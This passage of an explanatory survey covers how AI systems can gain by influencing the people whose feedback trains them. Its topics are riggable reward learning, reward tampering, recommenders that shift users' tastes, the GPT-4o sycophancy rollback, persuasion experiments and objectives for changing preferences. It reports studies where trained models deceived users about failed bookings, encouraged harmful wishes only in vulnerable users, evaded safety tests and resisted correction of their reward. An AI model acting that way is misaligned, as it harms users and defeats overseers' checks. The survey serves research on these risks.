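| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
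| Independent | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother, then follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Same | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the ordinary learner walks over to hear an answer it can already predict, because its rule counts only answers it has heard. When both parents will say "doctor", it avoids asking, because it values the money at half of 10 without an answer but would value it at nothing after hearing "doctor". An assistant with this kind of rule might avoid asking Maya about noise because it expects an inconvenient answer.

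This experiment shows how the theory works in a very simple world, but it can't tell us how often real systems would find such strategies. The scores depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the default had been to ask the father, the right career in the first row would have been medicine, and a counterfactual learner would have gone straight to the stethoscope. The remedy stops the system from choosing whose answer counts by having the developers choose beforehand.

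The system also has to predict what it would have learned under the default. In the grid, it can practise the same situation many times. Maya lives through each year only once, so the system can't observe how she would have answered the plain list, just as it can't observe her inaction baseline.

The remedy also makes it harder for people to correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", so developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. They also give an algebraic method that cancels the expected effect of each action on the learned reward, but it can produce strange goals, such as 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times another. If those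 functions were R_B and R_D, the goal would penalise the child for succeeding as a doctor.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same problem with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to change something as a means to more reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Even when there is such a path, the agent may have no reason to make the change.

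Maya's assistant is meant to influence its reward through its booking, which affects her night's sleep. It can also influence the reward along a second path, where its question affects her answer, which is then used to update the reward function. Everitt and colleagues call interference along this second path feedback tampering.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects it, and other squares let the agent change the reward function itself. A standard agent does best by changing it to reward both rocks and diamonds and then collecting everything. The paper compares several designs that avoid this:

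| Design | What the agent maximises | Incentive that may remain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward, with later changes taken into account | Today's reward function, knowing that a later one may guide its later actions | To keep its reward function from changing | It avoids the user who would correct it |
| Current reward, with later changes ignored | Today's reward function, as if it would guide all later actions | None to influence the reward function | It may make a later goal impossible to achieve |
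| Direct learning | The person's true reward function, inferred from what they say and do | To get more information | Developers have to specify how the evidence relates to the true reward |
| Counterfactual learning | The reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | To get more information | It may ignore a real correction that the default would not have prompted |

Direct learning, which includes assistance games, can give an agent an incentive to get more information. This is often welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. They suggest combining designs so that the agent learns about the person but plans as if its learning process will never change. The agent would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it caused trouble.

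The two papers use "uninfluenceable" slightly differently. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". Otherwise the frameworks match closely. Armstrong shows that the person's true reward function in the diagrams corresponds to part of the world μ in his framework.

The results depend on which arrows the diagram leaves out. For direct learning, Everitt and colleagues assume that the person's answers affect the world only through the agent's later actions. That assumption fails if Maya copies the hotel on her complaints and the hotel gives her a better room in response. The assistant may then have a reason to provoke a complaint.

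### A false report and a real change

Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to "a fixed, intended task". Armstrong and colleagues' framework allows a learning process to assign any reward function to any history, so it can also describe someone whose preferences really change, although it is less clear whether it gives useful answers about her.

Suppose first that Maya always wants quiet, but a badly worded question leads her to pick the station hotel. Her preference is a fact about the world, and her click is misleading evidence about it. An assistant that takes every click as her true preference is riggable, while one that correctly models how its wording affects her clicks is uninfluenceable. The framework handles this case well.

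Now suppose the assistant spends weeks praising the area around the station, until Maya really prefers it. Even if the assistant could read her final preference perfectly and served it, it would still be riggable, because its actions determine what that preference is. The framework can therefore detect steering even when nobody misreports anything.

An uninfluenceable process has to fix in advance which of Maya's possible preferences counts in each world. It can still allow for changes that would have happened anyway, because a reward function in this framework scores a whole history. The function can score January's hotels by the taste she would have had in January under the default policy, and June's by the taste she would have had in June. But the process can't count a change that occurs only because of what the assistant did, whether the assistant manipulated her or showed her an accurate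 review.

The framework's verdict also depends on how the developers write down the objective. Suppose persuading Maya costs 1 point. They could write the objective in two ways:

- There are two candidate reward functions, one for quiet and one for the station, and the assistant maximises whichever matches her final taste.
- There is one reward function, known from the start, which measures how well each hotel suits her taste when she stays there.

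In both versions, the best policy is to persuade her and book the station hotel, which scores 9 − 1 = 8 instead of 6. But only the first version is riggable. The second leaves nothing to learn about the reward function, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a more extreme example, in which a system with the fixed goal of making its human teacher smile could use drugs to do so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process and its candidate rewards can always be combined into one reward function, which no longer shows whether the process was riggable. Their definitions assess the learning process, and an objective can still reward changing the person even if the process meets them.

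Carroll and colleagues instead consider influence on the person's preferences. They call a setting "reward uninfluenceable" if each course her preferences could take is as likely under every policy as under inaction. Learning can still be riggable in such a setting, for example if the assistant can't change Maya's taste but can distort her clicks, and the learner trusts those clicks. Learning can also be uninfluenceable in a setting that isn't reward uninfluenceable, as when the assistant can change her taste but serves what she would have wanted under the default.

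They also define an incentive to influence someone towards a particular reward function, which exists if the person is most likely to end up with that function under an optimal policy but not under inaction. In the hotel example, Maya ends up preferring the station under the best policy and quiet under inaction, so the incentive exists in both versions of the objective. To apply this test, developers need an inaction baseline and a model of how her preferences respond to the assistant. The test also concerns the best possible policy, which a trained system may not find. The incentive also depends on the planning horizon, since an assistant scored on a single booking has little to gain from weeks of persuasion.

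Direct learning and assistance games both lose their protection if the assistant can change Maya's preferences, because its actions can then affect its reward through those preferences.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing that causal path from the objective while leaving it in the model of the world. In its example, a person stands on the shorter of two routes, and an agent can either push them into the river to get past or take the longer route. The objective scores each plan as though the person stayed there whatever the agent did, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the longer route. Maya's assistant would similarly score its plans as though its persuasion had no effect on her taste, so persuading her would lower a plan's score by 1 and gain nothing.

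This removes the reason to change her taste deliberately, but the assistant could still change it by accident. In the paper's experiment, an agent that sometimes acted at random occasionally pushed the person into the river and then took the short path. An assistant built this way would start booking station hotels if it accidentally talked Maya into liking them.

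## Influence on users in experiments and deployed products

The theory shows when a system would gain by influencing people, but not whether trained systems do so. Evidence on this comes from simulated users, a deployed product whose maker explained what went wrong, and experiments on people. Researchers know a simulated user's preferences exactly, but only because they wrote the rules by which those preferences change. With real people, they can observe only what someone says and does.

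### A recommender that shifts its users' tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences before it is deployed, and to train the recommender to change them less.

The method starts from logs of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users picked. It assumes a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for longer lists, in which an item's chance of being picked rises exponentially with how well it suits the user's current preferences. A neural network takes each user's history and estimates what she will prefer next. Training adjusts the network until those estimates, put through the formula, predict her actual choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it show a list to a simulated user, add her simulated choice to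 the history, and repeat.

They then score every chosen item by three sets of preferences: those the user has at that moment, those she started with, and those she would have had if the recommender had shown items at random, which serves as the inaction baseline. Suppose promotions have made a user love documentaries. A documentary is worth 8 by her present tastes, 2 by her original tastes and 3 by the tastes she would have had with random films, while a comedy is worth 5 by all three. A recommender that counts only her present tastes shows the documentary, while one that adds the three scores shows the comedy, which totals 15 against the documentary's 13.

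Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who chose less randomly once they had certain preferences. Predictable users were easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving people towards those preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement by present preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
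| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans further ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement, but people ended up with items that were worthless by their original tastes. Adding the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender had been trained on the combined score, which makes the rise in that score less impressive.

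Carroll and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which developers don't know how preferences change. They trained another penalised recommender entirely on users simulated by the network, and it scored 15.52 with the "real" users. The network also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score. It estimated 2.05, judged by the preferences people would have had under random recommendations, when the true figure was −1.09. A service that relied on such estimates could correctly identify which recommender shifts people's preferences more and still underestimate the shift.

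The researchers built this environment to reward changing users' preferences, so the experiment can't show how common that incentive is in real services. The penalty also applies to any unusual change, including a taste the user is glad to have acquired.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, to make well-rated replies more likely. They repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising.

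They chose four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tried it and enjoyed it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
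| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers changed that setting to have only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from the background information in the prompt, and encouraged harmful wishes only among the vulnerable 2%. It did this even when the prompt didn't describe those users as gullible.

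Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, did little in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so developers could have concluded that the problem was solved. Even without this remedy, standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

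The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was consistently best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it began asking users whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which travellers will discover at the airport.

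Language models played the users and followed fixed instructions about what to approve of. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn through training to exploit weaknesses in how people rate answers, but not that this training changes what people want. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly, so the experiment didn't test the slow persuasion that worries theorists.

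Later simulations found related failures. For example, Kongsilp's learners collapsed after polite shoppers thanked them when they had done nothing. But the more important evidence from 2025 and 2026 involves real people.

### The GPT-4o episode

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

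OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and gave no results from removing one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

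The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour and ability. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one. These tests compared ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on all of these measures, so the tests had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy directly. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

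Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider letting volunteers try some models early. The account was published too soon to show how these commitments worked in practice. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

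The episode is good evidence that a product can become more flattering while its ratings look good, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. People may have enjoyed flattery all along, and OpenAI published no measurements of what users wanted or believed before and after the update. OpenAI could have looked for a change by returning both A/B groups to the same version and comparing their later choices, as in the film service's withdrawal test.

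### What flattery does to judgement

A conversation can change someone's beliefs, behaviour or preferences, and these changes are easy to confuse. If Maya books the station hotel because the assistant told her about its new windows, her belief and behaviour have changed, but she still cares about quiet as much as she did before.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied judgements about personal conflicts. They first compared 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, they discussed a real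 conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | People | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
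| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own lives. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly affected either rating, so telling users that they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them.

These published effects are changes in belief and intention, rated straight after the conversation. They don't show how many people went on to apologise. The experiments also compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic replies persuading people that they were in the wrong.

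*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a control group that used neither. The ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned either way back towards the middle, by about 0.09 to 0.14 points on the study's scale. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the shifts were close to zero and not statistically significant. In that study, sycophancy removed the moderating effect of an ordinary chat rather than pushing people further from the middle.

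In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Stated willingness to return is weaker evidence of reliance than a record of who came back, but it helps explain why ratings might reward flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that users may reward chatbots more for avoiding disagreement than for adding praise. Participants had discussions of three or four exchanges with an objective chatbot, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective chatbot 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The sycophantic chatbots did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect. If users generally rated chatbots this way, training on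 their ratings would tend to keep a model from becoming more objective but would do little to make an ordinary model more flattering. However, the ordinary chatbot may already have been fairly agreeable.

### Writing assistants and companions

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions just by suggesting text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media or against it. The suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey. The experiment dates from the time of GPT-3, and the survey came directly after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted.

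It is also unclear whether people's answers changed because they learned new arguments or because they adjusted their views to match what they had just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines the writing process, using an assistant that takes a side on the same topic. The paper points out that even an assistant without an obvious opinion has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest. Maya's assistant, for example, could draft a hotel review that mentions the noise and leaves out the friendly staff.

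Companion chatbots offer a better chance to study slow changes because people use them for months, but the randomised studies are much shorter. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but this may be because lonely people used it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with the companion app Replika for 21 days and invited everyone who finished to a follow-up survey four weeks later.

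*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period but didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted for the many users who dropped out, but that doesn't establish whether the AI companionship or the loss of contact came first, since someone who is losing touch with friends may turn to a chatbot as a result. Lower well-being is also different from a changed preference, because a person can see less of her friends and still want their company as much as before.

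### How far a conversation can move people

A preprint from June 2026 compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four randomised experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. In the first experiment, the chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them:

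| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation and less closely with the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

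An attitude to a policy is a preference in the sense used here, because it ranks one policy above another. It can change because a person's beliefs change, even if her values stay the same. For example, she may come to support a tax because she now believes it will raise more money, while caring about public revenue as much as before. Since effects rose with the number of claims, new beliefs probably account for a good part of the shift in attitudes, though the experiments didn't measure how much.

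The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. When 2,782 people rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These effects came from a single conversation, but many people now talk to an assistant every day, and the study doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations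 fade or add up.

The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas an assistant that books hotels has no such instruction. The figures therefore measure what current systems can do when asked to persuade, rather than what they do by default.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

One response to these problems is to collect ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. For example, a false claim that a hotel is quiet can get an assistant a good rating if Maya rates its advice when she books, but not if she rates it after her stay.

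Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates outcomes because real ones take time to observe and some would harm people. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model acting as a "world model" generates what happens next. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome, and PPO or DPO then trains the assistant on the ratings. The world model may get facts wrong, but the facts it uses don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't raise its ratings by causing those errors.

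The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, with language models as the users and evaluators. In the shopping task, only the assistant could see every product's features. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the user and buying something unsuitable was worth −1. A suitable purchase was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £100 when the cheapest suitable product was £80 was worth 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the user's true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, though neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

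Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one way or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey wouldn't have found the problem, because people were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought (first row). This is the most direct evidence so far that training on immediate ratings can produce an assistant that misleads real people, although the ratings used in training came from simulated evaluators.

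The task suited the method. The researchers told participants what they needed, and participants chose between prepared questions and read prepared answers. Those who bought a product learned straight away whether it was suitable. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't regret missing a good product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages and distant consequences will need more elaborate simulations. For example, someone who doesn't apologise to a friend because a chatbot took her side may not notice the harm for a year.

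The timing of the rating also matters. In Williams and colleagues' smoking example, the simulated user enjoyed the first cigarette and then rated the assistant more highly, so feedback given slightly later rewarded the harmful advice. A rating given years later might have penalized it, but a developer would have to know how long to wait, and a world model would have to predict the illness.

Hindsight ratings also protect less against influence on preferences than against false claims. If the assistant's praise had made Maya like the area around the station, she would still give the booking a good rating the next morning, because she would have enjoyed her stay.

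## Which preferences to serve when they change

Suppose Maya's assistant has talked her into liking the area around the station, and it knows exactly what she wanted before, what she wants now, and what she would have wanted if it had kept quiet. It still has to decide which of these preferences to book for, and no further evidence about Maya can settle that. Carroll and colleagues separate this problem from the difficulty of measuring preferences by assuming that the system knows every reward function a person could come to have and how each action would change it.

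Their main example is Bob, who starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which makes him a sceptic again. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

As a sceptic, Bob never wants to see this content, even at times when he would be a believer, but as a believer he always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could reach.

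Most people would probably side with Bob the sceptic. But the same numbers fit Diana, who is tired when an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores them at 100 and −100. Many people would side with the later Diana here. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat both cases alike, so if both judgements are right, the rule gets one case wrong. One could object that the numbers leave out something important, such as whether Diana hired the trainer to push her. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice.

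### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R_t(θ) is the score that a person with reward function θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's reward function is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. In every row except the last, the system chooses the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
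|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_t(θ_t) | The person living through each moment judges it | It can pay to change people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ R_t(θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Objections made before the change count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R_t(θ₀) | Changing the person doesn't change the standard | It can lock in old preferences, or make the person unhappy |
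| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × R_t(θ) | It allows for changes that would have happened anyway | It can still reward influence, and gives no credit for better preferences the system helps someone reach |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the course of preferences as it would be under inaction | It rules out influence | It often leaves little to do except nothing |
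| Myopic reward | R_t(θ_t), for the current step only | The system can't plan to profit from later changes | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_t(θ*), where θ* is the reward function judged correct | It serves the right preferences, if someone can identify them | Someone has to choose θ*, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Pareto rule (ParetoUD) | Expected score at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ, with no further improvement possible for one θ except at another's expense | No version of the person does worse than if the system had done nothing | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

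Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracy content earns −100 over one step, compared with 10 for doing nothing, and 0 over two steps, compared with 20. Over three steps it earns 100, compared with 30, so the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the content. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

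Even if the scores are right, defending this result on the grounds that Bob ends up better off means adding a sceptic's scores to a believer's as though both used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues show that adding scores this way can favour influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. In their example, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but scores them at 25 and 20 once the system has influenced them. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. Letting Bob the sceptic give his objection enough weight to exceed the believer's gains would not help, because the believer could raise his scores in reply, and so on without end.

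The final reward objective creates an even stronger incentive to influence Bob. Converting him is worthwhile after a single step, because he scores that step at 100 if he has become a believer and at 10 if he is left alone. RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective if we treat each token as a step, since annotators judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced them.

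Under initial reward, nothing the system does can change the scores it is trying to maximise, but it can still change a person's preferences as a side effect of giving them what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could encourage him, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and score it at −10 a step. Under initial reward, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one despite his unhappiness, because he would have scored that life highly before he became one.

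The same objective can lock preferences in. If Bob is a believer when the system learns his reward function, the best policy keeps him one. If he later becomes a sceptic by chance, the system converts him back. Updating the reward function regularly wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Bob would say he wanted the content each time the system asked.

Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time under inaction, much like the counterfactual learning described earlier. This leaves room for people to change on their own. But Derek would go on dreaming of poetry if left alone, so under this reward the assistant should still push him into it. Clickbait causes a similar failure. Suppose a feed shows ordinary news by default. Readers who trust it score clickbait higher than news, but clickbait makes them disillusioned, and they then score everything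 lower. Under inaction they would have kept their trust, so the reward scores every step by the preferences of trusting readers. The best policy under this reward therefore shows clickbait every time, even after the actual readers have become disillusioned.

Constrained real-time reward avoids both failures by forbidding any policy that changes how the person's preferences develop. A film service could still improve its picture quality, but it could not promote documentaries if doing so made anyone like them more. The rule also forbids changes that the person would welcome both before and after they happened.

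### Influence that every version of the person accepts

The Pareto rule permits welcome changes. It starts from a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that a person with reward function θ would expect to give policy π. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. The rule never compares one version's scores with another's, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale.

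Suppose, for example, that Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor considers staying undecided the worst outcome now, and would still think so after becoming either one. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, although the rule doesn't determine which. Constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor undecided, because both careers change Taylor's preferences.

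The Pareto rule permits only inaction for Bob. As a sceptic, he gives his highest score, 10, to every step in which the system does nothing. Each step of conspiracy content lowers the sceptic's total by 110, so any policy that shows it breaks the rule, however much Bob would enjoy it as a believer. For the same reason, the trainer may never nudge Diana.

In effect, every reachable reward function has a veto, and a system that can change people in more ways makes more reward functions reachable. If Maya's assistant could turn her into someone who hated receiving any help, the rule could block help she wants now. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too conservative, but they reply that developers should reconsider building a system that can do nothing unambiguously good.

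This table shows the best policy in three of the examples, with Bob starting as a sceptic and enough steps for his conversion to pay:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Newsreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
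| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait while the reader trusts the feed |
| Pareto rule | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Privileged reward is missing because its result depends on which reward function the developers choose. Constrained real-time reward and the Pareto rule avoid the harmful influence in all three cases, but only because they choose inaction each time, which for the feed means showing news, its default. Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to expose failures. The examples prove that each failure is possible, but don't show how often it would occur in a deployed product.

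### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers recommend short planning horizons to discourage influence, while others have found cases where a longer horizon helps. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps.
- It gives influence more time to repay its cost, as in Bob's third step.
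- It brings later harm into the calculation, which can make influence stop paying.

Shortening the horizon reverses all three. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1 step, possible but not worthwhile with 2 to 5 steps, worthwhile with 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again with 16 or more.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about real-time reward. It covers a person with two possible reward functions in a finite world where every action has a certain result. One particular action changes the person, and the change can't be undone. Let r̄ be the reward per step, averaged over an endless run. If there is a positive number ε such that

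r̄(after the change) − r̄(best policy that never changes the person) > ε

then, once the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person. The proof works because bringing about the change has a limited cost, while the gain keeps growing with the number of steps. Suppose persuading Maya to like station hotels costs 30 points in all, and each later booking then scores 9 instead of 6. Persuasion doesn't pay over the next ten bookings, but it does after that. Bob falls outside the theorem because he can become a sceptic again, although his case follows the same logic.

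A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard either, as clickbait shows. Clickbait brings immediate reward, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it. A system that looks further ahead will mostly avoid it, because disillusioned readers give lower scores from then on. The theorem's condition fails here, since the average reward is lower after the change. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They warn that longer horizons could also give a recommender an incentive to encourage addiction, though they leave open whether real recommenders find such strategies.

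A system's effective horizon can also be longer than it appears. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time, but it chose the video that it predicted would lead to the most watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that long-term planning would have found.

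### Preferences about changing

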